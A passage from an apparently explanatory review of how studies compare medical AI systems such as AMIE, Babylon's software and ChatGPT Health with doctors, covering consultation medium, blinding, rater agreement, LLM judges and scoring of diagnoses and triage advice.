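| AMIE, overall | 72.4% | 73.7% | 79.7% |
| Doctors, overall | 55.6% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| AMIE, history-taking | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Doctors, history-taking | 57.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| AMIE, clinical reasoning | 92.5% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| Doctors, clinical reasoning | 75.0% | 80.0% | 76.2% |

Speaking instead of typing raised the doctors' overall score by 11 points and AMIE's by one. Most of the doctors' difficulty with text was in taking the history, where AMIE led them by 21 points when both typed and by less than one point when both spoke. The medium made much less difference to the doctors' clinical reasoning, where AMIE led by at least ten points in all three media.

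These results suggest that text chat handicaps doctors but explains only part of AMIE's advantage. AMIE's overall lead was 16.8 points by text, 7.0 by voice and 10.8 by video. On these figures, the use of text chat accounted for between a third and three-fifths of its lead by text.

That is a rough estimate. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the doctors' overall score runs from 48.5% to 62.5% by text and from 60.5% to 73.0% by voice. A Gemini model did the scoring, and AMIE runs on Gemini models, so the scoring may have favored AMIE's style. The pilot also used a much newer AMIE than the 2025 text study, so the fraction may not apply there. If typing made the doctors in that study skip questions too, the missing answers can't have affected AMIE's diagnoses much, because it diagnosed about equally well from their interviews and its own.

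### Clinicians under rules made for a machine

Google ran other comparisons by text chat. Saab and Freyberg (2025), in *AMIE gains vision*, describe a version of AMIE that can discuss images and documents during the conversation. A patient can send a photograph of a rash instead of describing it, but the doctor still has to type. Nagda and colleagues report that AI matched or exceeded doctors in this setting too. They also say the study may underestimate physicians, because physicians are more used to consulting by phone or video.

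Another text study changed the doctors' job as well as the medium. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), a version that interviews the patient but must not offer a diagnosis or any personal medical advice. It writes up the case and drafts a message to the patient, and a senior doctor checks, edits and approves both. This is a sensible way to keep a human responsible for an AI's advice, but it isn't how doctors normally work.

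Two groups of clinicians worked through the same 60 cases under the same rules. One group had 20 early-career primary care doctors. The other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients but often work under a doctor's supervision.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
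| Consultations without personal medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |

A language model scored the diagnoses. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the danger signs on the case checklists, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups.

One doctor broke the rules by doing something that would be helpful in an ordinary consultation. A pregnant patient asked about the dose of her epilepsy medicine, and the doctor ended the conversation by promising to order blood tests, explaining that the dose might need adjusting. This counted as a mistake because the supervising doctor hadn't yet approved the plan.

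g-AMIE also had help in following the rules. A second program checked each message for medical advice before the patient saw it, and could rewrite the message up to three times. The clinicians had no such check and no specific training in working this way. Vedadi and colleagues point out that medical schools often teach students to link history-taking to diagnosis, which may make it harder for doctors to question a patient while keeping their conclusions to themselves. They write that the study "likely underestimates clinicians' capabilities".

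The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the doctors on many measures. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this group was more familiar with this kind of restricted interview. The group also had more experience, with medians of eight and six years compared with the doctors' 4.5, but that is the weaker explanation because experience made no significant difference to the ratings within the group. If familiarity was the reason, some of g-AMIE's lead over the doctors also came from the doctors' unfamiliarity with the task.

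## Blinding and the judges

Judges rate each consultation or list of diagnoses, and most people qualified to do this already have opinions about AI. Blinding is meant to keep those opinions out of the scores by hiding whether a doctor or a machine did the work. This is harder than in a drug trial, where two pills can look identical, because doctors and software write and talk differently. Judges in a nominally blinded study can often tell which is which.

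### What each kind of blinding prevents

Patient actors who know they are talking to software may play the patient differently. Nagda and colleagues cite research in which people who thought they were talking to a chatbot described their symptoms less well than people who thought they were talking to a physician. If actors did the same, the software would have a poorer history to work from, and blinding the judges afterwards couldn't correct for that.

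Judges who know whether an answer came from an AI or a doctor may rate it higher or lower for that reason. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, people in a large online sample rated written answers to patients' questions. They found the chatbot's answers more empathic overall, but also gave higher empathy ratings to any answer they believed came from a physician, regardless of who wrote it. The highest ratings went to chatbot answers that the researchers had attributed to a physician.

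The people analysing the results also have to make decisions, such as whether to count a consultation that crashed. If they know the two sides only as "A" and "B" until they have decided, they can't settle doubtful cases in favour of the side they prefer.

Researchers can't blind doctors to their own role in a study, but they can keep the diagnoses from them, as Shah and colleagues did. Otherwise, a doctor who had already heard about a case from its writer would need to ask very few questions.

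Researchers can also hide what the study is about from the judges. For *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), 108 physicians rated records from a random sample of 5,666 clinic visits. They didn't know which visits belonged to the AI group, and the researchers told them nothing about the AI tool or the study's hypotheses. Hiding the subject is easier when clinicians see the patients in both groups, because a judge reading chatbot transcripts will soon suspect that AI is involved.

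### How judges can tell

Tu and colleagues published two text consultations with the same simulated patient, a 45-year-old with chest pain, one conducted by a doctor and the other by AMIE. The doctor asks several short questions at a time and starts one of them with a lower-case letter. AMIE begins by saying it is sorry to hear about the discomfort, writes full paragraphs and puts some words in capitals for emphasis. Afterwards the doctor lists five possible diagnoses and AMIE lists ten. A specialist who had read a few such pairs could probably tell quickly which of the remaining consultations were AMIE's.

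An answer's tone can reveal its source to judges as much as its length can. In the study of AI empathy, the chatbot's answers had more structure, more validation of the patient's feelings and more praise for seeking help, while the physicians' were more directive and seemed more hurried. In a spoken consultation, long pauses and an artificial voice are also clues.

Google's three main comparisons handled blinding differently. In the text study, the researchers didn't tell the actors whether they were talking to AMIE or a doctor, and instructed both AMIE and the doctors never to reveal whether they were human. The specialists then rated the two consultations in random order without labels. Tu and colleagues call the study double-blind, but they concede in their supplement that AMIE's style was "notably different", which limited the blinding in practice.

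In the AI co-clinician study, the actors knew whether they were talking to a doctor or an AI, but not which of three AI systems it was. They also scored each consultation immediately afterwards. The actors were residents and the doctors were senior physicians at the same two hospitals, so junior doctors were knowingly scoring their seniors. Shah and colleagues adjusted their analysis for how harshly each resident scored overall, but this can't remove any tendency to be kinder to doctors than to software. Such a tendency probably can't explain the doctors' 22-point lead on physical examination, but it might explain their eight-point lead on management plans.

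In the study of AMIE by video, a separate panel of doctors did the medical scoring, and AMIE and the doctors it was compared with used the same video-call program with no face on screen. But Nagda and colleagues write that complete blinding "remained challenging", because AMIE's synthetic voice sounded different from a doctor's. The judges had the recordings, so they could hear the difference too. If they shared the online raters' preference for physicians, AMIE's real lead was larger than the published one. Recognising AMIE could have inflated its lead only if the judges favoured AI, which is hard to know without asking them.

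### Asking judges to guess

A simple way to check the blinding is to ask the judges who they think produced each answer, preferably after they have scored it, so that the question doesn't influence the score. If the judges can't tell and the two sources are equally common, about half the guesses should be right.

In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six senior British diabetes specialists and a system built on GPT-5.1 answered the same questions from patients about their glucose readings. The specialists then rated the system's answers and one another's without labels, and guessed whether a clinician or a language model had written each one, or said they weren't sure. They gave the AI's answers an average of 4.37 out of 5 and their colleagues' answers 3.58. If they could recognise the AI's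 writing, any prejudice against it wasn't strong enough to bring its average below the doctors'.

Brodeur and colleagues did more to disguise the source when they compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans for real patients with those of the patients' own clinicians. They cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite both plans in a standard format. The judges guessed the source correctly for 59.2% of the 98 patients (95% confidence interval 49.5% to 68.9%), which is compatible with chance but also with being right two times out of three. They didn't guess the source of the original versions, so it's unclear how much the disguise helped.

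Blinding can also be in doubt when judges identify the source correctly much less than half the time. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read diagnostic discussions of 31 published cases, with one discussion of each case by an AI system called CaBot and one by a human expert. They named the source correctly in 26% of 62 attempts. People who couldn't tell the texts apart would have been right about half the time, so these physicians had noticed a difference but mislabelled it. One of them thought that a human expert's text had "AI speech patterns". The physicians also rated CaBot's discussions higher, and if they favoured texts they took to be human, their mistake would have helped CaBot.

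The result of a blinding test also depends on how success is defined. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) tested whether 32 experienced clinicians could pick out the AI-written case report in five pairs each. The researchers counted clinicians who got three or fewer right as unable to consistently tell the reports apart, and most fell into this group. But a clinician who could tell them apart 70% of the time would still have a 47% chance of getting three or fewer right. Pooling all 160 guesses would have been a better test.

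Judges can correctly guess which answers came from an AI even when the writing style doesn't reveal it. A judge who believes that AI gives more thorough answers may guess "AI" whenever an answer is thorough, and be right because the AI's answers really were more thorough. Studies should therefore report the share of correct guesses and give separate scores for the answers judges believed were human and those they believed were AI.

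### What blinding costs

Disguising the answers can remove some of what the judges are supposed to assess. Brodeur and colleagues found the final diagnosis among AMIE's first three suggestions for 73 patients and in fourth to seventh place for another 15. If the clinician had listed only three conditions for one of those 15, and AMIE's list had been cut to match, the judges would not have seen its correct answer. Whether that's unfair depends on how useful a correct answer in sixth place is to a patient.

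Rewriting has a different drawback. AMIE ran on Gemini models in that study, so the judges read the clinicians' plans in wording from the same family of models. This hides who wrote each plan well, but it can also make a muddled plan clearer or a clear one less so. The researchers checked 270 of the altered outputs by hand to make sure that they kept the medical content.

Babylon hid differences in wording by making the doctors in its role-play study choose from the software's own list of conditions. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the results in either direction.

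The closed list always included the reference diagnosis, so a doctor who only half remembered its name could recognise it. But the list could also have made the doctors' answers worse. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has strained a chest muscle by coughing and wants to add "but rule out a clot in the lung". If the list has no entry for a strained chest muscle, the doctor has to leave it out or choose something less accurate, and cannot add the remark about the clot. The judges then see a cruder answer than the doctor would have given a patient. The closed list may therefore have raised the doctors' scores for finding the reference diagnosis while lowering the judges' opinion of their answers as a whole.

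A better method would be to let the doctors write freely and have a clinician who isn't otherwise involved translate both sides' answers into standard terms. One group of judges could score the translated versions and another the originals, to show how much the translation changed.

### Babylon's three judges

Three judges rated the lists of diagnoses from the role-play study as poor, okay, good or excellent. One was a senior doctor and the other two were GPs employed by Babylon. The judges saw the lists in random order, without labels. The table gives the share of lists each judge rated "okay" or better.

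| | Babylon's software | The seven doctors, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 (senior doctor) | 83.0% | 78.2% to 97.9% |
| Judge 2 (Babylon GP) | 52.0% | 76.9% to 93.8% |
| Judge 3 (Babylon GP) | 53.0% | 51.3% to 82.4% |

The study would have found the software's lists about as good as a doctor's if it had used only the first judge, but worse than every participating doctor's if it had used only the second.

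Baker and colleagues suspected that the two GPs disliked long lists. They adjusted the software to show fewer conditions, which made it more likely to leave out the right one, and repeated the ratings. Both GPs then rated the software markedly higher. This supports the explanation, but the new scores aren't a fair result for the software, because its makers had changed it after learning what the judges disliked, while the doctors were not told that shorter lists would score better or given a second try.

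In *Paper Review*, Coiera objected that only one of the judges was independent and that the study didn't report how well the judges agreed. Using employees as judges was a mistake, though there's no sign here that they favoured their employer, since they gave its product much lower scores than the outside judge did. Even with the labels removed, employees may recognise their own product's lists, having seen hundreds of them, and may have come to share its developers' ideas about what a good list looks like.

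Judges can lack full independence in other ways. Brodeur and colleagues' eight judges have the same initials as eight of the paper's co-authors, who worked at hospitals, not at Google. They had no product to sell, but people who have spent months on a project usually hope it will succeed. The judges also rated AMIE's conversations, which ended with AMIE telling the patient its possible diagnoses. A judge who read a patient's conversation first could have recognised AMIE's list, although the modest rate of correct guesses suggests this didn't happen often.

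### How well judges agree

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement, because two judges who accept almost everything will agree most of the time without paying much attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two judges each accept 80 of 100 lists and agree on 70 of them. Their decisions must then look like this:

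| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A accepts** | 65 | 15 |
| **Judge A rejects** | 15 | 5 |

If each judge accepted 80% of the lists at random, both would accept a list 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would reject it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They would therefore agree on 68% of the lists by chance. The judges agree on 70%, which is hardly better and gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06.

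Tu and colleagues used a different version, Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is always 50%. For the same two judges, it gives (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.40. They used it to measure how often the three specialists on each case agreed on whether AMIE had done at least as well as the doctor. Randolph's kappa was above 0.6 for 31 of the 32 measures and 0.51 for the remaining measure, asking about medication.

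Tu and colleagues chose Randolph's kappa because the specialists seldom rated AMIE below the doctor, and other statistics can give odd results when one answer is rare. The choice is reasonable, but it makes the high values less impressive. If each specialist had said "at least as good" for a random 95% of cases, any two would have agreed 90.5% of the time. Randolph's kappa would then be 0.81, which Tu and colleagues class as "almost perfect", while Cohen's would be zero. The published figures show that the specialists shared a favourable view of AMIE, but not that they agreed about which of its consultations were weak.

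Tu and colleagues used three specialists and took the middle score, which at least keeps one eccentric judge from deciding the result. If the scores are 5, 4 and 1, the middle score is 4 and the average is 3.3. This method would have been useful protection against a judge like Judge 2.

Guo and colleagues show how many judges a study may really need. They calculated the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers and not from differences between judges. For overall quality it was 0.27 with a single judge and 0.53 with the average of three. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *n* judges is

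reliability = *n* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

where *r* is the figure for one judge. By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 11 judges per answer. For clinical accuracy, where a single judge's figure was only 0.09, it would take about 42.

A study can detect a large average difference even when ratings of individual answers are unreliable, because errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of ratings. But the low reliability makes rankings of individual doctors doubtful. Among the answers written by clinicians, the correlation for a single judge was 0.05, so these specialists hardly agreed about which of their colleagues' answers were better.

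### General scales and case checklists

Raters use a general scale to answer the same question about every consultation, such as "How empathic was the doctor?", usually by choosing one of five ratings. They use a case checklist to record whether the interviewer did particular things that this patient needed. Shah and colleagues used both. Their checklist items scored 0, 1 or 2 points, with a description of what earned each score. Before the study, their raters scored the same consultations and discussed their differences.

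Two residents each played the patient in ten of the cases, which allowed the researchers to check whether both ranked the doctors, AI co-clinician and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime in the same order. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With three competitors there are three pairs to compare. If the residents agreed on the order of two pairs and disagreed on the third, tau would be (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. (The version in the study also adjusts for ties.)

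| Case checklist | Tau | General scale | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 0.92 | Asking about family history | 0.86 |
| History-taking | 0.88 | List of possible diagnoses | 0.71 |
| Danger signs | 0.71 | Management plan | 0.64 |
| Physical examination | 0.71 | Empathy | 0.44 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.55 | Explaining clearly | 0.14 |
| Triage | 0.55 | Addressing the patient's concerns | −0.06 |

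The residents agreed well about whether the interviewer had asked about family history, which is a matter of fact. They agreed much less about clarity, and not at all about who had addressed the patient's concerns. If only one rater judges each consultation, the winner on "addressing concerns" mostly reflects that rater's preferences.

However, factors other than the judges also affect the agreement shown in the table. Each resident rated their own consultation, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the two conversations. A low tau is also to be expected when competitors perform similarly, and on triage the doctors and AI co-clinician had identical scores. GPT-Realtime was far behind on most checklist categories, which made part of the ranking easy. Both residents also knew when they were rating a doctor, so a shared bias would have made them agree more.

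The stronger argument for checklists is that they picked up problems the general scales missed. AI co-clinician's general ratings for diagnosis and management were close to the doctors', but the checklists showed that it often left out essential steps. In a depression case, it didn't screen properly for self-harm. In a case of unstable angina, it insisted that the patient go to the emergency room but wouldn't recommend particular tests.

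Shah and colleagues cite older research on medical exams in which general ratings were more reliable and more valid than checklists. They suggest that this may not hold for AI. A plausible reason is that the doctors in their recordings spoke less fluently when they were less sure about a condition, so an examiner could learn something from how they spoke, whereas AI co-clinician stayed articulate even when it failed to ask important questions.

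Checklists have a weakness too, because whoever writes them decides what earns a point. Nagda and colleagues used both a 20-point checklist for each case and general scales, which seems best as long as the scores stay separate. Adding them together would let a pleasant manner make up for a missed danger sign. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published evaluations, reports that higher empathy ratings sometimes went with answers further from the scientific consensus and potentially more harmful.

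### Language models as judges

If reliable scores take 11 judges per answer, researchers may want to use a language model instead. Tu and colleagues tested AMIE with seven patient personalities in each of their 159 cases. Having three specialists read all 1,113 conversations would have meant 3,339 readings, so they used a model to check the diagnoses. This is a fairly safe job for a model, since it only has to decide whether two diagnoses match, such as "COPD" and "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease". It had to answer yes or no, and could accept a diagnosis more specific than the reference.

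Judging the quality of a conversation is harder. Tu and colleagues had AMIE itself rate conversations on four of the general scales. They first gave it examples that specialists had rated and asked it to explain each rating, then had it use those explanations as a guide to rate new conversations. For each case, they checked whether AMIE's ratings gave the same result as the median specialist rating, either the same side ahead or a tie. AMIE's ratings matched the median result about as often as individual specialists' ratings did.

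This is better than it might sound, because each specialist's own score helped determine the middle rating, which gave the humans an advantage. But the specialists usually preferred AMIE's consultations, so a judge that always chose AMIE would also have matched them often. The researchers compared their method with random guessing in proportion to how common each outcome was, which is too easy to beat. If specialists preferred AMIE in 70% of cases, the doctor in 10% and neither in 20%, such guesses would be right 54% of the time, and always choosing AMIE 70%.

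In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), blinded physicians and automated judges rated answers to patients who had left hospital, and they ranked the systems differently. The physicians preferred the answers from every version of the AI to those written by other physicians, mainly because the AI's answers were more complete. They saw less difference in accuracy.

Outside medicine, language models used as judges have tended to favour longer answers and writing that resembles their own. Both biases would favour a chatbot over a doctor. Human judges may also prefer longer answers, so Guo and colleagues included word count in their analysis. The AI's answers were longer, but length didn't explain their higher scores. Studies with automated judges could run the same check. They could also use a judge from a different developer than the system under test, which Google's pilot of text, voice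 and video consultations did not do.

Nagda and colleagues treat automated scores as a guide for development. They warn that the scores vary somewhat between runs, may not match clinicians' ratings, and can't replace a randomised study with human judges. As a reasonable compromise, researchers could have clinicians score a random sample of consultations and report how closely the model's scores match theirs, separately for the doctors and the software. A single overall figure could hide a serious bias. If a model ranked the consultations perfectly within each group but scored the software half a point too high every time, its scores would still correlate well with the clinicians' but could wrongly show the software outperforming the doctors.

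## Scoring diagnoses and urgency advice

A study can score two results of a consultation, the list of possible diagnoses and the advice on how soon to seek care, without asking anyone to rate the conversation. Researchers still have to choose how to score them, and that choice can determine whether the doctors or the software score higher.

### Scoring a list of diagnoses

Most studies use one or more of these measures:

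top-*k* accuracy = cases with the reference diagnosis among the first *k* conditions listed ÷ all cases

recall = relevant conditions listed ÷ all relevant conditions

precision = relevant conditions listed ÷ all conditions listed

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is a kind of average that stays low if either precision or recall is low.

Suppose kidney stones are the only condition that counts as relevant for the man with flank pain. A doctor lists three conditions, with kidney stones first, and a program lists ten, with kidney stones sixth.

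| | Doctor's list of three | Program's list of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | Right | Wrong |
| Top-3 | Right | Wrong |
| Top-10 | Right | Right |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 33% | 10% |
| F1 | 50% | 18% |

The two lists score the same on recall and top-10 accuracy. The doctor's list scores higher on precision and F1, but only because it is shorter. Moving kidney stones from sixth place to first would leave the program's precision at 10%, because precision doesn't depend on the order of the list.

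Adding conditions to the end of a list can never lower recall or top-*k* accuracy, and it usually lowers precision. F1 is meant to balance precision and recall, but it can give the same score to very different lists. Suppose a patient might have any of four conditions. A list of three that includes two of them, and so misses half, has an F1 of 57%. A list of ten that includes all four, along with six that don't fit, has the same F1.

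In Tu and colleagues' text study of AMIE, the form required at least three conditions. AMIE listed ten and the doctors averaged 5.36, so AMIE's longer lists could improve its score only after third place. By the specialists' marking, its lead was already significant for the first condition alone.

Scoring by precision would have put AMIE at a disadvantage. With a single reference diagnosis, a list of ten can't score above 10%, while a list of five can reach 20%. The form required three conditions, which capped everyone's precision at 33%, so precision figures from studies with different forms aren't comparable.

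### Babylon's diagnostic scores

For the role-play study of 2018, Baker and colleagues counted only the disease that each vignette described as relevant.

| | Babylon's software | Average of seven doctors | Lowest and highest doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80.0% | 83.9% | 64.1% to 93.8% |
| Precision | 44.4% | 43.6% | 33.9% to 56.5% |
| F1 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 46.7% to 68.1% |

The software and the doctors had nearly identical averages, and Baker and colleagues call their performance comparable. That is fair for precision but overstates the software's recall, leaving aside whether such small gaps exceed chance. Six of the seven doctors had higher recall than the software. The seventh, Doctor B, scored 64.1%, and without that score the doctors' average would have been about 87%. Two doctors beat the software on both recall and precision, while the software beat only Doctor B on both.

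The software's recall depends partly on its settings. It lists only the conditions that pass a threshold, which accounts for both likelihood and severity. Babylon chose the thresholds using other vignettes. Loosening them produces longer lists, with higher recall and lower precision. Baker and colleagues found that different settings could bring the software's recall and precision close to those of particular doctors, such as Doctor E, who had a recall of 90.0% and a precision of 33.9%.

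Researchers should therefore fix the threshold before the test and show how the scores change at other thresholds. If a doctor has higher precision than the software at the same recall, list length cannot explain the difference.

In the same study's test on 30 of the Harvard vignettes, the winner depended on the measure.

| | Babylon's software | Average of three doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Reference diagnosis first | 70.0% | 75.3% |
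| Reference diagnosis in top three | 96.7% | 90.3% |

Each gap amounts to fewer than two cases out of 30. Someone could promote the software by quoting the bottom row or defend doctors by quoting the top one. To prevent this, researchers need to name their main measure before they see any results. The best measure depends on what the list is for. Top-1 accuracy matters more if patients are likely to read the first condition and stop, while top-3 accuracy makes more sense if a clinician will examine the patient and can rule out the wrong suggestions.

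### Near matches and acceptable alternatives

Someone has to decide what counts as a match before calculating any of these scores. If the reference diagnosis is kidney stones and a doctor writes "renal colic", the name for the pain that stones cause, a strict marker could reject it, while a lenient one would accept it and might also accept "urinary problem", which is too vague to be useful. Strict matching tends to put doctors who write in their own words at a disadvantage, because software chooses from standard terms that often resemble the answer key.

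Tu and colleagues had three specialists decide by majority vote whether each diagnosis matched. They then varied the standard, from requiring an exact match to accepting any highly relevant diagnosis, and AMIE stayed ahead. Repeating the analysis this way takes little effort, and a lead that holds across different standards is more convincing.

They also scored the lists by counting a match with any diagnosis in a set of acceptable alternatives. This makes sense when a conversation can't settle the diagnosis, but it means a list can earn full credit without including the disease the patient has, and a longer list has more chances to include something acceptable. When the specialists did the marking, AMIE led at every list length on this measure too. When the language model did the marking, AMIE's lead became significant only once the first five conditions counted, compared with the first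 four for the reference diagnosis.

Patients with nothing newly wrong are particularly hard to score. Ten of the 159 cases were mainly of this kind, including a patient whose constipation had already cleared up. The form required at least three conditions, so a doctor who correctly believed the patient was well still had to list other possibilities. AMIE appeared to do better on these ten cases too, but the difference wasn't significant. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that much of a family doctor's work is ruling out disease. A study that reflected this would need to accept "no new illness" as a complete answer.

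### Safe and appropriate advice

For urgency, Baker and colleagues scored advice against the range of acceptable levels that a senior doctor had set for each vignette. The six levels were self-care, pharmacy, a GP within a week, a GP within six hours, the emergency department and an ambulance. The researchers used two definitions:

- Advice is safe if it is at least as urgent as the judge's minimum.
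- Advice is appropriate if it falls within the judge's range.

If acceptable advice for a feverish patient with back pain ranges from seeing a GP within six hours to going to the emergency department, telling the patient to see a GP within a week is unsafe. Telling the patient to call an ambulance is safe but not appropriate.

A program that always recommended an ambulance would be 100% safe. If the judge accepted an ambulance in ten cases out of 100, it would also be only 10% appropriate. A safety score therefore means little on its own. (Babylon's safety figures also can't be compared with those in the study of eight apps, which used a more lenient definition.)

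Judged by the senior doctor's ranges, Babylon's software gave safe advice in 97.0% of cases and the human doctors in 93.1%, but they gave appropriate advice almost equally often. Appropriate advice is always safe, so subtracting the appropriateness score from the safety score gives the share of advice that was too urgent. The table shows this share using the senior doctor's ranges and those of the three Babylon GPs.

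| Ranges set by | Not urgent enough: software | Not urgent enough: doctors | Appropriate: software | Appropriate: doctors | Too urgent: software | Too urgent: doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctor | 3.0% | 6.9% | 90.0% | 90.5% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| GP 1 | 10.0% | 10.8% | 74.0% | 83.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| GP 2 | 19.0% | 24.7% | 75.0% | 71.5% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| GP 3 | 10.0% | 12.9% | 81.0% | 83.6% | 9.0% | 3.5% |

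The software was more cautious than the doctors, whoever set the ranges. It gave advice that was too relaxed less often and advice that was too urgent more often. By the senior doctor's ranges, three of the seven doctors made only the dangerous kind of mistake, giving advice that was too relaxed.

Baker and colleagues conclude that the software was safer with only a minimal loss of appropriateness. That fits the senior doctor's row well. With GP 1's ranges, however, the software was less than one point safer, which is too little to justify being 9.5 points less appropriate.

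### Averages that hide missed emergencies

Another approach is to number the urgency levels and measure how far the chatbot's level is from the correct one. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) uses four levels, from A (1) to D (4), and subtracts the correct level from the chatbot's. If a chatbot rates an emergency one level too low and a mild case one level too high, its errors are −1 and +1. Its average signed error is zero, the same as for a chatbot that got both right. Its average absolute error is 1, which shows that it made mistakes but not whether its ratings were too high or too low.

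That study therefore used a simpler main measure, the share of emergencies that a chatbot rated as less urgent. The chatbots also rated their own confidence. Of the 1,665 confidence ratings available, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. Giving less weight to less confident answers would not have removed these errors.

Adding mild cases to a study can also make its under-triage rate look smaller, because they leave little or no room for advice that is too relaxed. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports on 150 answers from each of three chatbots to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases but 8.0% of the 50 high-risk ones. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 13.3% and 22.0%.

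As in the 2015 audit, the mix of cases also determines what a program with no skill could score. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, 25 of the 50 vignettes needed immediate emergency care, so always recommending the emergency department would have been right half the time. The six models averaged 89.11%. Every triage study should publish this no-skill score next to its results.

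### Weighing errors by harm

None of these measures reflects that a missed heart attack is worse than a wasted trip to hospital. Babylon's software chooses its advice using expected harm, which does take this difference into account.

Suppose a patient's chest pain has a 10% chance of being a heart attack and a 90% chance of being indigestion. Sending the patient home with a heart attack counts as 100 points of harm, sending them to the emergency department with indigestion counts as 5, and correct advice counts as 0.

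harm of staying home = 0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 0 = 10

harm of going to hospital = 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

Hospital is the better advice, although it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

Researchers can use the same points to score a whole study. Suppose there are 100 such patients, ten of whom are having heart attacks. A doctor who sends one heart attack patient home and makes no other mistakes has an accuracy of 99% and a harm score of 100. A program that catches every heart attack but sends 15 people with indigestion to hospital has an accuracy of 85%, but its harm score is lower, at 15 × 5 = 75. If an unnecessary hospital visit counts for 7 points instead of 5, the program's harm score rises to 105, which is worse than the doctor's.

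The result depends on weights that no one can measure exactly, so it matters who chooses them. Babylon derived the weights in its software from real and simulated cases. Using those weights to score the study would have favoured the software, because the doctors had never seen them. Independent clinicians and patients should set the weights before the study, and researchers should report how much the weights can change without changing which side scores better.

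Babylon's published percentages allow a rough version of that check. Suppose each piece of advice that was too urgent counts as one unit of harm, and each that wasn't urgent enough counts as *w* units. By the senior doctor's ranges, the software's harm per 100 cases is 3.0*w* + 7.0 and the doctors' is 6.9*w* + 2.6, so the software does better if *w* is above about 1.1. The break-even value of *w* is about 0.4 with GP 2's ranges, 1.9 with GP 3's and 13 with GP 1's.

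If under-triage is more than 13 times as bad as over-triage, the software's record is better under all four sets of ranges. That weighting is easy to accept for a patient who is sent home with a heart attack, but harder for one who sees a GP next week when tomorrow would have been better. The percentages don't distinguish between these errors, so a proper harm score would need the advice given in each case.

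### Half of emergencies missed?

The most widely reported triage result of 2026 came from a test that involved no doctors. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it from 9 to 11 January. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reports that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies.

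The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Each of the 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether something like cost or transport made it hard to get care. That gave 960 responses. Three of the study's physicians set the right level of urgency. They accepted only one level for half the vignettes, and the table covers that half.

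| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health didn't send any of the home-care patients to the emergency department. Its errors with them mostly consisted of recommending a routine appointment.

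The 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios. According to the study's supplement, ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, but it under-triaged diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in only 5 of 32. In an additional test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it did not under-triage any of these emergencies in 128 responses. Pooling all six emergencies would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%.

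A peer reviewer raised this in the published review file, and added that the system wasn't really being tested 960 times if the variants hardly affected its answers. Both points are right, so the result is strong evidence about one asthma patient but weak evidence about emergencies in general.

The asthma patient is a 36-year-old man who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used his inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health usually told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often noting that he could still speak in full sentences. The physicians accepted only the emergency department as correct for this case, although they accepted either of two answers for 24 other vignettes. If they had also accepted 24 to 48 hours here, the under-triage rate would have been 5 out of 32, or 16%.

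A score based on the level of urgency can also miss a safety failure. In one vignette, a 27-year-old has had thoughts of suicide. ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in all 32 responses, which the physicians counted as acceptable. But a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results.

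### How the answer format changed the result

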